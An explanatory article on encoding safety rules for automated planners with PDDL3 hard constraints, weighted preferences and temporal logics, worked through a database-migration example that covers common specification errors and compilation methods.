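# Enforcing safety rules at planning time: PDDL3 constraints and preferences, LTLf and LDLf

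## Plans, traces and the two moments at which a rule can be enforced

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Often the steps along the way matter as much as reaching the goal. *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) gives the example of a chemistry robot that has to turn on the fume cupboard before it starts a hazardous reaction. The main languages for writing such rules are the constraints and preferences of PDDL3, a version of the standard Planning Domain Definition Language, and two temporal logics, LTLf and LDLf, which describe finite sequences of states. A planner that receives its rules in one of these languages can discard every plan that breaks them before anyone carries out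 a step.

### The planning model

The classical planning problem, as Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, define it, is to find a finite sequence of actions that turns a given initial state into a state satisfying a given goal. An atom is an elementary fact, either true or false. A state is the set of atoms true at one moment, and whatever is missing from the set is false. An action has a precondition, which the current state must satisfy before the action can happen, and an effect, which lists the atoms that the action makes true and those that it makes false. If state s satisfies the precondition of action a, then executing a produces the state

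s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) holds the atoms that a makes false and add(a) those that it makes true. The word "classical" signals certainty. The initial state is fully known and every action has exactly one outcome, so a planner can calculate all later states without touching the world. (Where outcomes are uncertain, a fixed sequence no longer suffices and a strategy has to replace it.)

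The running example is an administrator who has to move a database to a new server and delete the old copy. The situation is described by the atoms backed-up, migrated, verified, old-deleted and notified, which are all false at first. The administrator has five actions.

| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| backup | none | backed-up | – | 1 |
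| migrate | none | migrated | verified | 1 |
| verify | migrated | verified | – | 1 |
| delete-old | migrated | old-deleted | – | 1 |
| notify | none | notified | – | 2 |

Migrating makes verified false because a fresh copy is one that nobody has checked yet. The goal is migrated and old-deleted.

Five atoms allow 32 states, of which 20 are reachable here, and each further atom doubles the number of possible states. This growth is why planning is hard. Bacchus and Kabanza point out that even restricted versions of the planning problem are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

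A plan is a sequence of actions. Its trace is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that the plan passes through, starting with the initial state, so a plan of n actions has a trace of n + 1 states. Before PDDL3, a plan was valid if each action's precondition held when the action was executed and the last state satisfied the goal. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes how the plan checker VAL tests this by trying to execute the plan one precondition at a time, then comparing the final state with the goal.

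The plan "migrate, delete-old" passes that test. Its trace is ∅, {migrated}, {migrated, old-deleted}, and its cost of 2 is minimal because the goal needs both actions. No careful administrator would run it, though, because it deletes the original without making a backup or checking the new copy.

### What a goal on the last state cannot express

The obvious repair is to add backed-up to the goal. The planner may then return "migrate, delete-old, backup", at a cost of 3, which takes the backup after the original has disappeared. A cleverer goal does not help either. Compare two plans:

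- backup, migrate, delete-old
- migrate, backup, delete-old

Both plans are executable and end in the state {backed-up, migrated, old-deleted}. A condition on the last state depends only on that set, so it accepts both plans or rejects both. The rule "back up before migrating" accepts one and rejects the other, so no condition on the last state can express it.

The administrator could instead make backed-up a precondition of migrate, because backed-up stays true once it has become true. In general, though, a precondition applies only to the state in which the action happens, so it can mean something different from a rule about the whole plan. For example, the plan "backup, migrate, verify, migrate, delete-old" satisfies the rule "verified before old-deleted", because verified was true in an earlier state. But the second migration produces an unchecked copy, so verified is no longer true when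 the plan reaches delete-old, and a precondition "verified" on that action would block the plan. Here the precondition is stricter and arguably what the administrator had in mind, which shows how much the exact wording of a rule can matter.

There is also a principled reason to keep rules separate from preconditions. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, observe that some restrictions are legal constraints or operating procedures rather than physical limits, and that every plan must respect them even though an agent could ignore them. For example, an agent can migrate a database without backing it up first, even if a procedure requires the backup.

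Gerevini and Long therefore changed the definition of a valid plan so that the entire trace, not just the last state sₙ, must satisfy the goal. They read a goal condition with no temporal operator as a condition on the last state. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact version, in which a plan is valid if and only if every precondition holds when its action takes place, the last state satisfies the goal, and the trace satisfies every constraint.

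Suppose the administrator imposes two rules, "backed-up before migrated" and "verified before old-deleted". The optimal valid plan is now "backup, migrate, verify, delete-old", with a total cost of 4.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (start) | ∅ |
| 1 | backup | {backed-up} |
| 2 | migrate | {backed-up, migrated} |
| 3 | verify | {backed-up, migrated, verified} |
| 4 | delete-old | {backed-up, migrated, verified, old-deleted} |

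The goal requires two of the four actions and the rules require the other two, so no valid plan is shorter, and the rules double the number of actions needed. No other order of the four is valid.

### Reading a trace with a finite automaton

Much of the work on temporal rules relies on finite automata. A finite automaton has a finite set of automaton states, including an initial state and some accepting states. It reads a trace from left to right, and at each planning state a fixed table determines the next automaton state. The automaton accepts the trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. Three automaton states are enough for the rule "backed-up before migrated": waiting (the initial one), clear and broken.

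| Automaton state | If the planning state contains migrated | If it contains backed-up but not migrated | If it contains neither | Accepting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| waiting | broken | clear | waiting | yes |
| clear | clear | clear | clear | yes |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | no |

On the four-step plan above, the automaton reads ∅ and stays in waiting, then reads {backed-up} and moves to clear, where it stays. On "migrate, delete-old", it reads ∅, then {migrated}, and enters broken, which it never leaves. Zaman and Neary call such a state a sink, meaning that it is not accepting and no accepting state is reachable from it, so a trace that enters a sink has violated the rule whatever follows.

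The automaton records information about the history that the planning state lacks. The planning state is {backed-up, migrated} after both "backup, migrate" and "migrate, backup", but the automaton is in the state clear after the first sequence and broken after the second. A planner that searches over pairs of planning state and automaton state can therefore distinguish the two histories. The methods that compile rules into ordinary planning problems mostly work by adding this kind of memory.

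### Rules that break and rules that wait

A plan violates the rule "backed-up before migrated" at the step where migrated becomes true without an earlier backup, and no later action can undo the violation.

Suppose the administrator adds a rule that users must receive a notice at some point. The four-step plan violates this rule, but no single step causes the violation, because the notice could still be sent after any of them. An automaton for "notified at some point" has two states, pending (not accepting) and done (accepting), and no sink. The plan violates the rule because it ends while the automaton is still in pending. Inserting notify anywhere in the plan repairs it and brings the cost to 6.

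LiftedTCORE, one of the compilers of Mantenoglou and colleagues, rewrites a planning problem so that an ordinary planner can solve it, and it handles the two cases differently. For rules of the form "this holds in every state" or "that comes before this", it adds preconditions that block any action about to cause a violation. If the initial state already breaks such a rule, it reports that the problem has no solution, because no later action can undo the violation. For rules of the form "this holds at some point" or "after this, that must follow", there is no action to block, so the compiler adds a fact that records whether the rule is currently satisfied and makes that fact part of the goal. For an "after this, that must follow" rule, the fact can become false again when a new trigger occurs, so only its value at the end of the plan counts.

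All this depends on the plan having an end. In an endless sequence of states, no finite stretch could refute "notified at some point". Bauer and Haslum point out in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* that the standard semantics of linear temporal logic concerns infinite sequences, while a finite plan produces only a finite trace, so planning needs its own interpretation. One common workaround is to treat the last state as repeating forever. The end of the plan acts as a deadline for any requirement still unmet. An explicit deadline has the same effect earlier. The rule "notified within five steps" breaks at the fifth step if notified is still false after it.

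### Before execution and during it

There are two moments at which someone can enforce these rules.

Enforcing rules before execution means building them into the planning problem. A plan then counts as a solution only if it solves the original problem and its trace satisfies every rule. Zaman and Neary prove this kind of guarantee for robots whose planners also have to find grasps and movements. In their example, a robot arm has to move a white block and a red block from one tray to another. One rule keeps both blocks out of a marked danger region, and another forbids moving the red block until the white one is in place. The plan found without the rules satisfies the symbolic goal, but it carries the blocks through the region and in the wrong order. After the researchers compiled both rules into the problem, an unmodified planner returned a plan that went around the region and moved the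 white block first.

Enforcement during execution leaves the choice of actions to the agent and checks each step. Suppose an agent tries to run "migrate, delete-old" under the administrator's two ordering rules, while a supervising program tracks an automaton for each rule. The supervisor blocks migrate because it would put an automaton into the broken state. If the agent then thinks to make a backup, it can migrate. It tries to delete the old copy, is blocked again, verifies, and then deletes, which produces the same four-step sequence. In this domain, an agent that keeps trying can always recover this way, because no action makes another permanently unavailable. In many other domains recovery is not always possible, and monitors and shields, the main kinds of runtime supervisor, handle this differently.

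Even here, the supervisor only refuses actions. It does not make the missing backup, so an agent that can't work out what else to do will stall. The notice to users is even harder to enforce this way, because when the agent finishes its work without sending one, a supervisor that can only veto actions has nothing to veto. A planner given the rule from the start, by contrast, puts notify into the plan.

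Run-time enforcement can do better than planning-time enforcement when the planner's model is wrong, but only if the supervisor checks the actual state of the world. A planner's guarantee covers only the trace it calculated. If the backup command reports success but writes an empty file, "backup, migrate, verify, delete-old" is still a valid plan by every definition above, even though the database has no backup. A supervisor that inspects the file before permitting the migration will catch the failure, but one that relies on the command's success report will not.

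### From search advice to rules for plans

Temporal rules were first used in planning largely to make planners faster. Bacchus and Kabanza first presented their approach in 1995 and built it into TLPLAN, a planner that constructs plans forwards from the initial state. Its user supplies advice in a temporal logic, for example that once block B is on block C it should stay there until A is on B. TLPLAN tests this advice against the sequence of states built so far. Earlier systems had mostly used only the planner's current situation, whereas this advice could also depend on the states that led up to it. Bacchus and Kabanza found that good advice often made intractable problems tractable. The University of Toronto's page on TLPLAN records an award for distinguished performance at the 2002 planning competition.

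In 1996 the same two researchers applied the idea to goals. They proposed that a goal should describe desirable sequences of states, instead of the traditional desirable final states, and that a plan is correct if it produces one of those sequences. Such goals, now known as temporally extended goals, can express safety requirements, deadlines and conditions that must be maintained. The logic is much the same as for search advice, but a badly written goal lets a harmful plan count as correct, whereas bad advice wastes computing time or hides a good plan.

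PDDL3 brought this into the field's common language. Gerevini and Long designed it for the fifth International Planning Competition in 2006 and took the basic meaning of its temporal operators from TLPLAN. Earlier competitions had given computing time a central role, and the organisers wanted to put more weight on the quality of the plans, so they needed a way to describe what makes one plan better than another. Safety was not the main motive, and it appears in Gerevini and Long's report mostly as a reason for allowing constraints in the file that describes a whole domain, as well as in the file for a single problem. The competition's page, IPC-5's *PDDL3.0*, lists hard constraints both as control knowledge and as restrictions on which plans are valid.

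## Writing hard rules as PDDL3 trajectory constraints

A trajectory constraint is a PDDL3 rule that the trace of every valid plan must satisfy. It applies a temporal operator to one or two conditions on a state, such as `(backed-up)` or `(and (migrated) (not (verified)))`. In PDDL, the operator comes first and brackets enclose the whole expression.

### The ten operators

In the table below, the trace is s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, φ and ψ are conditions on a single state, and t, u and v count steps. Gerevini and Long formally defined the first eight operators but explained hold-during and hold-after only informally. The table follows Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2024), in *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3*, for those two.

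| Constraint | The trace satisfies it if |
| --- | --- |
| `(at end φ)` | φ is true in sₙ |
| `(always φ)` | φ is true in every state |
| `(sometime φ)` | φ is true in at least one state |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | the states in which φ is true, if any, form one unbroken stretch |
| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | for every sᵢ in which φ is true, ψ is true in some sⱼ with j < i |
| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | for every sᵢ in which φ is true, ψ is true in some sⱼ with j ≥ i |
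| `(within t φ)` | φ is true in some sᵢ with i ≤ t |
| `(always-within t φ ψ)` | for every sᵢ in which φ is true, ψ is true in some sⱼ with i ≤ j ≤ i + t |
| `(hold-during u v φ)` | φ is true from step u up to, but not including, step v; if n ≤ u, φ is true in sₙ |
| `(hold-after t φ)` | φ is true in some sᵢ with i > t; if n ≤ t, φ is true in sₙ |

Gerevini and Long treat a bare goal condition as "at end" so that existing goals keep their meaning. In standard temporal logic, however, a bare condition applies to the current state, which is the first state when the formula is evaluated over a whole trace.

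If a plan ends before a `hold-during` interval begins, the condition must hold in the plan's final state. Under `(hold-during 10 20 (maintenance-mode))`, a plan of four actions has to finish in maintenance mode, even though it never reaches step 10. This makes sense if the world stays as the plan left it.

Safety rules should probably avoid `hold-after`, because its sources define it differently. In the table's definition, φ need only hold in one state after step t. Gerevini and Long propose a dummy fact d that is true only from time t, together with `(sometime-after d φ)`. If d stays true through the last state, their encoding requires φ there too. Green, ChrisE2018 and Dolejsi write in *Domain*, a page of the community reference Planning.wiki, that φ must remain true forever after the given point. Suppose a plan has five steps and verified is true after step 3, false after step 4 and true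 after step 5. The plan violates `(hold-after 2 (verified))` on Green and colleagues' reading but satisfies it on the other two. Someone who wants verified to stay true can write `(hold-during 3 1000 (verified))`, whose upper bound no plan will reach.

### The administrator's rules, state by state

The two ordering rules of the running example become:

```
(:constraints
  (and (sometime-before (migrated) (backed-up))
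       (sometime-before (old-deleted) (verified))))
```

The plan "backup, migrate, verify, delete-old" satisfies both.

| State | Backup rule | Verification rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s₀ = ∅ | migrated is false, nothing to check | old-deleted is false, nothing to check |
| s₁ = {backed-up} | nothing to check | nothing to check |
| s₂ = {backed-up, migrated} | backed-up was true in s₁ | nothing to check |
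| s₃ = {backed-up, migrated, verified} | backed-up was true in s₁ | nothing to check |
| s₄ = {backed-up, migrated, verified, old-deleted} | backed-up was true in s₁ | verified was true in s₃ |

The plan "migrate, backup, delete-old" breaks both.

| State | Backup rule | Verification rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s₀ = ∅ | nothing to check | nothing to check |
| s₁ = {migrated} | **broken**: backed-up was false in s₀ | nothing to check |
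| s₂ = {backed-up, migrated} | **broken**: backed-up was false in s₀ and s₁ | nothing to check |
| s₃ = {backed-up, migrated, old-deleted} | backed-up was true in s₂ | **broken**: verified was never true |

In s₃ the backup rule has nothing left to complain of, but one failing state is enough to make the plan invalid.

In `sometime-before`, the condition that triggers the rule comes first and the condition that must precede it comes second, which is easy to get backwards. If the administrator writes `(sometime-before (backed-up) (migrated))` by mistake, the optimal plan is "migrate, verify, delete-old". This plan satisfies the reversed rule because it never makes a backup, so the planner reports success without a warning.

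### Where the rules go

A PDDL task consists of a domain file, which describes the available actions and is shared by many tasks, and a problem file, which gives one initial state and one goal. Either file may contain a `:constraints` block. Gerevini and Long intended the domain file's block for "safety conditions, or operating conditions, that are not physical limitations". The administrator's backup rule is such a condition because it applies to migrations of any database.

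*BNF Grammar of PDDL3.0*, the language's official grammar by Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues, specifies that constraints in the problem file add to those in the domain file. Someone who writes a new problem can therefore tighten the domain file's rules but can't relax them without editing that shared file. The grammar also allows only hard constraints in the domain file, while the problem file may also contain preferences, which a plan may violate for a penalty.

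A domain file usually doesn't name the objects of a particular problem, so its rules need a quantifier:

`(forall (?d - database) (sometime-before (migrated ?d) (backed-up ?d)))`

The position of the quantifier changes the meaning of a constraint. `(forall (?d - database) (sometime (backed-up ?d)))` requires each database to be backed up at some point, while `(sometime (forall (?d - database) (backed-up ?d)))` requires all the backups to exist at the same time. If the backup disk has room for only one copy at a time, a plan can satisfy only the first constraint.

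### Errors that a planner will not report

The operator `sometime-before` requires a strictly earlier state. Suppose the administrator gets a new command that makes `backed-up` and `migrated` true in one step. Its trace, ∅ followed by {backed-up, migrated}, breaks the backup rule because `backed-up` is not true in any state before the migration. If the command backs up the data before migrating it, the rule blocks a harmless action. The rule `(always (imply (migrated) (backed-up)))` accepts the command and still rejects "migrate, backup, delete-old" at s₁.

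Constraints also apply to the initial state, so `(always (backed-up))` makes the running example unsolvable because backed-up is false at the start. Replanning can cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the administrator backs up, migrates, gets interrupted and asks for a new plan from the current state. The new trace begins with {backed-up, migrated}. Migrated is true in s₀ and no state precedes s₀, so the backup rule is already broken and no plan can repair it, although the administrator did everything in the right order. Gerevini and Long give an example rule that a truck may visit one city only after another, and they guard against this problem by adding in brackets that no truck is initially in the city that must come later. The version with `always` and `imply` also works after replanning because it doesn't depend on earlier states.

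A rule whose trigger never occurs is satisfied vacuously. In the running example the goal forces the deletion, so the verification rule always applies. Take old-deleted out of the goal and the planner can skip the verification by never deleting anything, which is fine. But Gerevini and Long also give the rule that a used taxi must be cleaned if it is at the depot:

```
(forall (?t - taxi)
  (sometime-after (and (at ?t depot) (used ?t)) (clean ?t)))
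```

They point out that a taxi that never returns to the depot needs no cleaning, so a planner that minimizes cleaning can leave dirty taxis elsewhere. Vacuous satisfaction also hides mistakes. If the domain declares both `deleted` and `old-deleted`, and the rule uses the one that no action makes true, every plan satisfies the rule.

Time bounds in `within` and `always-within` can also cause trouble, because their unit depends on whether actions have durations. Without durations, the bound counts happenings, where a happening is everything that takes effect at the same moment. A six-hour copy and a one-second email each count as one happening. `(within 1 (notified))` rejects the plan that makes a backup and then notifies, but accepts the plan that does both in parallel. If someone later gives the actions durations, the same number counts time units, so the rule changes meaning even if nobody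 edits it.

The remaining errors arise because people think of procedures in terms of events, like "migrate only once" or "take a fresh backup after migrating", while PDDL3 constraints refer to facts that are true in states. Many facts stay true long after the event that produced them.

The constraint `(at-most-once (migrated))` does not enforce "migrate only once". `at-most-once` limits a fact to one unbroken stretch of being true, and nothing makes `migrated` false again, so the constraint allows any number of migrations. Gerevini and Long can express "each block should be picked up at most once" as `(at-most-once (holding ?b))` because the hand stops holding a block when it puts it down, so a second pick-up starts a new stretch. Similarly, `(sometime-after (migrated) (backed-up))` does not enforce "take a fresh backup after migrating", because `sometime-after` accepts the same state as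 well as later ones. The plan "backup, migrate, verify, delete-old" satisfies the constraint without a second backup, since the old backup is still there when `migrated` becomes true.

### The stale check

In the running example, the most dangerous error of this kind concerns verification. The plan "migrate, verify, migrate, delete-old" illustrates it if we set the backup rule aside.

| State | Facts | `(sometime-before (old-deleted) (verified))` | `(always (imply (old-deleted) (verified)))` |
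| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s₀ | ∅ | nothing to check | true |
| s₁ | {migrated} | nothing to check | true |
| s₂ | {migrated, verified} | nothing to check | true |
| s₃ | {migrated} | nothing to check | true |
| s₄ | {migrated, old-deleted} | satisfied, because of s₂ | **broken** |

As in the five-step plan discussed earlier, the old verification still counts after the second migration.

A planner that minimises cost would not choose this plan, since the second migration costs 1 and achieves nothing. But many planners return a valid plan without minimising cost, and in a more realistic model a second migration might pick up records users have added since the first. A person or another program may also write the plan and use the rule only to check it.

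The constraint in the last column of the table, `(always (imply (old-deleted) (verified)))`, fixes this by requiring the current copy to be verified in every state where the old one is gone. It allows the plan "backup, migrate, verify, delete-old". It is stricter than a precondition on delete-old because it also forbids a new migration after the deletion. This seems right, since there would be nothing left to migrate from. Gerevini and Long's report spells the keyword `implies` in its examples, but the official grammar has only `imply`, so a parser that follows the grammar will reject `implies`.

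But the repair works only because the migrate action makes verified false. If the domain omitted that effect, verified would stay true through the second migration, and the repaired rule would accept the plan too.

### What the operators cannot express

PDDL3 constraints have three deliberate limits. Temporal operators cannot be nested. Action preconditions cannot contain temporal operators, so "this copy has been verified at some time" cannot be a precondition of delete-old unless the author adds a fact that records it. Constraints can refer only to states, not to actions.

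The grammar also combines constraints only with `and` and `forall`, so you can't write "either this rule or that one". Rewording the rule often helps. For example, "a backup or a snapshot at some time" becomes a single `sometime` constraint with the `or` inside.

Gerevini and Long limited PDDL3.0 because the competition's entrants had little time to adapt their planners. They considered nesting an obvious extension and gave examples of rules that can't be written without it. One such rule, "Every time a truck arrives at the depot, it must stay there until loaded", needs an until operator, which PDDL3.0 does not have. They left out "next", the standard temporal logic operator for the following state, on principle. When actions run in parallel, an unrelated action may produce the next state, so a rule about "the next state" may apply to the wrong one. They thought that always-within captured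 what people usually need. LTLf and LDLf lift most of these restrictions.

The ban on mentioning actions can make a rule impossible to state. Suppose again that migrate does not reset verified. Then "migrate, verify, migrate, delete-old" and "migrate, verify, verify, delete-old" pass through exactly the same states:

∅, {migrated}, {migrated, verified}, {migrated, verified}, {migrated, verified, old-deleted}.

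The former plan deletes the original when only an unchecked copy remains, while the latter is redundant but safe. No constraint on states, in PDDL3 or any other language, can accept one and reject the other, because both plans produce the same sequence of states.

### Constraints on actions

In *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022) prove the general point with a similar pair of plans, in which two different actions lead to the same state. To fix this, they apply the operators to the sequence of actions instead of states. They keep `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before` and `sometime-after`, and add two operators. `(always-next φ ψ)` requires that an action of kind ψ immediately follows every action of kind φ, and `(pattern φ₁ … φₖ)` requires actions of the given kinds in the given order, but allows other actions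 between them.

Several of the administrator's difficulties then disappear. `(at-most-once (migrate))` forbids a second migration because it counts occurrences, not stretches. `(sometime-after (migrate) (backup))` requires a new backup after the migration. `(always-next (migrate) (verify))` rules out the stale check even if the model doesn't reset `verified`, but it also forbids any other action, even a notice to users, between a migration and its verification.

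The pattern operator requires the steps of a procedure to occur in order, but it doesn't forbid extra steps. For example, the plan "migrate, backup, migrate, verify, delete-old" satisfies `(pattern (backup) (migrate) (verify) (delete-old))`, even though the first migration happens before any backup exists.

An author can get a similar effect in plain PDDL3 by adding a fact for each relevant action and changing the action's effects to make that fact true. Bonassi and colleagues object that the author must then carefully revise the domain for every new set of rules, whereas action constraints need only the actions' names. They leave rules that combine actions and states to future work.

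Their experiments tested whether giving a planner such constraints as advice helps it solve problems, not whether it makes plans safer. They took 160 problems from five domains of the 2006 planning competition and gave the planner LAMA the same knowledge in different forms. They could express this knowledge as PDDL3 state constraints in only three of the domains, which is some evidence that the restriction to states matters in practice. On the 100 problems from those three domains, LAMA solved 75 without advice, 86 with state constraints and 92 with action constraints.

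### Constraints on quantities and deadlines

PDDL3 allowed conditions on numbers from the start. One of Gerevini and Long's examples uses `always-within` to give a rover 10 time units to reach its recharging point once its energy has dropped below 5. The administrator could write `(always (>= (free-space) 50))` to keep the new server's disk from filling up. Planners that could handle such rules were lacking. The recent compilers by Mantenoglou and colleagues, for instance, support only `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before` and `sometime-after`, without numbers or deadlines.

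Bonassi and colleagues (2024) cover all ten operators and allow arithmetic in the conditions. They introduce a counter τ that starts at zero and increases by one with every action. Most of the timed operators then reduce to untimed ones. For example, `(within t φ)` becomes "sometime, φ and τ ≤ t", and `(hold-during u v φ)` becomes "always, if u ≤ τ < v then φ", plus a condition for plans that end early. Only always-within needs separate treatment, because new triggers start new deadlines.

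They tested the method on 512 problems they wrote for the purpose, including a set in which aircraft must refuel within a given number of steps once their fuel drops to a threshold. The better of their two versions solved 351. OPTIC, the strongest of three planners with built-in support for PDDL3 constraints, solved 71. These totals somewhat overstate the new method's advantage, because OPTIC could not read the largest domain, which had 192 problems, and was unstable on some others. Excluding the problems that gave OPTIC trouble, the new method solved 156 and OPTIC solved 55. In a purchasing domain with few numbers, an older planner, MIPS-XXL, solved 25 of the 40 problems, while the new method solved 12.

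OPTIC was unstable with `within`, `always-within` and `hold-during`, so an author who needs a deadline should test whether the chosen planner enforces it. The new method handles only actions without duration, so `(within 10 (notified))` means within ten actions. It still cannot handle a rule that users must hear about the migration within ten minutes.

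## Writing soft rules as PDDL3 preferences, and what the weights do

If no plan can satisfy a hard rule, the planner returns nothing, and an administrator may not want to call off a whole migration because one notice can't go out. For such cases PDDL3 has the preference, a rule that a plan may break at a price. The author gives the rule a name, marks it as a preference and states the price in the plan metric, the numerical expression that the planner tries to minimise:

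```
(:constraints
  (and (sometime-before (migrated) (backed-up))
       (sometime-before (old-deleted) (verified))
       (preference notice
         (sometime-before (migrated) (notified)))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-cost) (* 5 (is-violated notice))))
```

The backup and verification rules are still hard constraints. The new line adds a preference for telling users about the migration before it happens, and the metric adds a penalty of 5 to any plan that migrates without telling them first.

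*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long) defines a preference as true in every trace, so a preference can never make a plan invalid. If a plan breaks the condition inside a preference named `notice`, the only effect is on `(is-violated notice)`, which counts the preferences with that name that the plan breaks. A preference whose name is missing from the metric therefore does nothing, and the planner will not warn about it.

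### How violations add up

Several preferences can share a name, so the position of a quantifier changes the count. Gerevini and Long illustrate this with a group of tourists who should all see Paris:

```
(preference VisitParis
  (forall (?x - tourist) (sometime (at ?x Paris))))

(forall (?x - tourist)
  (preference VisitParis (sometime (at ?x Paris))))
```

If three tourists miss Paris, `(is-violated VisitParis)` is 1 with the quantifier inside the preference and 3 with the quantifier outside.

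The quantifier's position can reverse what the planner does. Suppose the administrator has ten databases, each needing its own notice at a cost of 2, and the weight is 5. With the quantifier inside the preference, sending all ten notices costs 20 and avoids a single penalty of 5, so the optimal plan sends none. With the quantifier outside, each notice costs 2 and avoids its own penalty of 5, so the optimal plan sends all ten.

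A preference can also appear in an action's precondition, and then a plan incurs the penalty each time it applies the action while the preference is unsatisfied. If `migrate` has the precondition `(preference saved (backed-up))` and nothing has been backed up, the plan "migrate, verify, migrate, delete-old" incurs the penalty twice. A plan that violates a preference about the whole trace incurs the penalty only once, however often or however long it does so. Under a preference to keep 50 GB free at all times, a plan that dips below the limit for one step gets the same penalty as a plan that fills the disk and leaves it full.

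Gerevini and Long left degrees of violation to later versions of the language, but an author can imitate them with several preferences. In one of their examples, a depot can hold each type of goods at levels 0 to 4. Three preferences with weights 12, 10 and 8 together give a penalty of 30 for an empty depot, 12 for level 1, 10 for level 2, 8 for level 3 and nothing for level 4.

### When a weight is too small

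In the running example, three plans compete. Write w for the weight of the notice.

| Plan | Action cost | Total | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| backup, notify, migrate, verify, delete-old | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| backup, migrate, verify, delete-old | 4 | 4 + w | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| backup, migrate, notify, verify, delete-old | 6 | 6 + w | 7 | 8 | 11 |

With w = 5 the optimal plan sends the notice in time, and with w = 1 it doesn't send one. At w = 2 the two plans tie and the planner may return either. A late notice is never optimal, because it adds as much to the metric as a punctual one and still incurs the penalty. Users might well prefer a late notice to none, but this metric doesn't account for that.

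Other costs can exceed any finite weight, which is a problem for safety rules. If a new mail system raises the cost of notify from 2 to 6, then at w = 5 sending the notice gives a total of 10 and skipping it gives 9, so users stop hearing about migrations although nobody has changed the rule. Several small preferences can also outweigh a large one. Suppose the administrator turns the backup rule into a preference with weight 10, and eleven departments each have a preference of weight 1 for a deadline that leaves no time for a backup. Making the backup adds at least 11 to the total because of the missed deadlines, while skipping it adds 10, so the optimal plan skips it.

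### When a large weight works like a hard rule

Let A be the lowest total among the plans that satisfy the rule, and B the lowest total among those that break it, leaving out the penalty for the rule itself. Every optimal plan satisfies the rule exactly when

w > A − B.

In the example, A is 6 and B is 4, so any weight above 2 will do.

The difficulty is knowing A and B in advance. Gerevini and Long point out that a rule which must take priority over fuel or time needs a weight higher than any possible consumption, and that this may be impossible to determine. They suggest squeezing the other cost into a fixed range instead:

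```
(:metric minimize
  (+ (is-violated C) (- 1 (/ 1 (total-time)))))
```

A plan that takes 4 time units contributes 0.75 to the second term, and a plan that takes 1,000 contributes 0.999. The term never reaches 1, so no saving in time can outweigh breaking C. This requires a time unit small enough that every plan takes at least 1 unit. A plan lasting 0.25 units would contribute −3, so it could break C and still beat a plan that takes 1 unit and satisfies C. The division also rules out planners that can only add up action costs.

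Even a sufficient weight doesn't guarantee that the plan follows the rule unless the planner finds an optimal plan. A planner that stops at a suboptimal plan may return one that breaks the rule, because a plan with a penalty of a million is still valid. This is easy to check afterwards if costs are never negative, since a plan whose total cost is below the rule's weight w can't have broken the rule.

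The remaining difference from a hard rule appears when no plan can comply. Suppose the mail server is down, so the notify action is unavailable. With a hard notice rule, the planner reports that the problem has no solution. With a preference of weight 1,000,000, it returns "backup, migrate, verify, delete-old" at a total of 1,000,004. Returning a plan that breaks the rule may be right for a courtesy notice but probably isn't for a backup, and the planner will do this whatever the weight.

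### Compiling soft goals into action costs

Most planners don't support preferences, but many can minimise the total cost of a plan's actions. Keyder and Geffner (2014) prove in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* that this is enough to handle soft goals, which are preferences about the plan's final state. In their model, each soft goal p has a utility u(p), and the utility of a plan π is the sum of the utilities of the soft goals it achieves minus its cost c(π).

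Take the weaker wish that users receive a notice at some point before the plan ends, with utility 5. Since nothing makes notified false again, this is the same as a soft goal on the last state. The compiled problem contains four additions:

- a free action `end`, after which none of the original actions can happen
- a new hard goal, `settled`, which is false at the start
- a free action `collect`, which makes settled true if notified is true
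- an action `forgo`, which costs 5 and makes settled true if notified is false

`collect` and `forgo` can only run after `end`, and each deletes a fact that both need, so a plan contains exactly one of them. The `end` action matters for goals that can become false again. Without it, a plan could include collecting the reward for `verified` and then migrating again, which would leave an unchecked copy.

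The correctness argument has two steps. Every plan for the compiled problem consists of a plan π for the original problem, then `end`, then one `collect` or `forgo` for each soft goal, and every original plan extends to a compiled one in this way. The compiled plan π′ costs c(π) plus the utilities of the goals that π misses. Missed utilities are all utilities minus achieved ones, so

c(π′) = Σ u(p) − u(π),

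where the sum runs over all the soft goals. That sum is the same for every plan, so the cheapest compiled plan is the original plan with the highest utility. In the example, the plan with a notice has utility 5 − 6 = −1 and compiled cost 6, while the plan without one has utility −4 and compiled cost 9. Each pair adds up to 5.

Keyder and Geffner handle penalties the same way. A penalty of 10 for ending in a state where old-deleted is true and verified is false becomes a reward of 10 for ending in any other state.

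With m soft goals, the closing `collect` and `forgo` actions can come in m! orders with the same total cost, and a planner can waste time exploring them. Keyder and Geffner therefore fix one order.

### Compiling soft rules about the whole trace

The last state doesn't show whether the notice came before the migration, so the planner needs a record of the order. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) uses monitoring atoms, which are extra facts that track a preference's status during the plan. The notice preference needs two, `notified-seen` and `notice-violated`, both false at the start, and the compilation changes only two actions.

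| Action | Added effect |
| --- | --- |
| notify | makes notified-seen true |
| migrate | makes notice-violated true if notified-seen is false |

In the plan "backup, migrate, notify, verify, delete-old", migrate makes notice-violated true. The later notify sets notified-seen, but no action can clear notice-violated. After `end`, `collect` requires notice-violated to be false, so the plan has to use `forgo`, which adds the penalty w.

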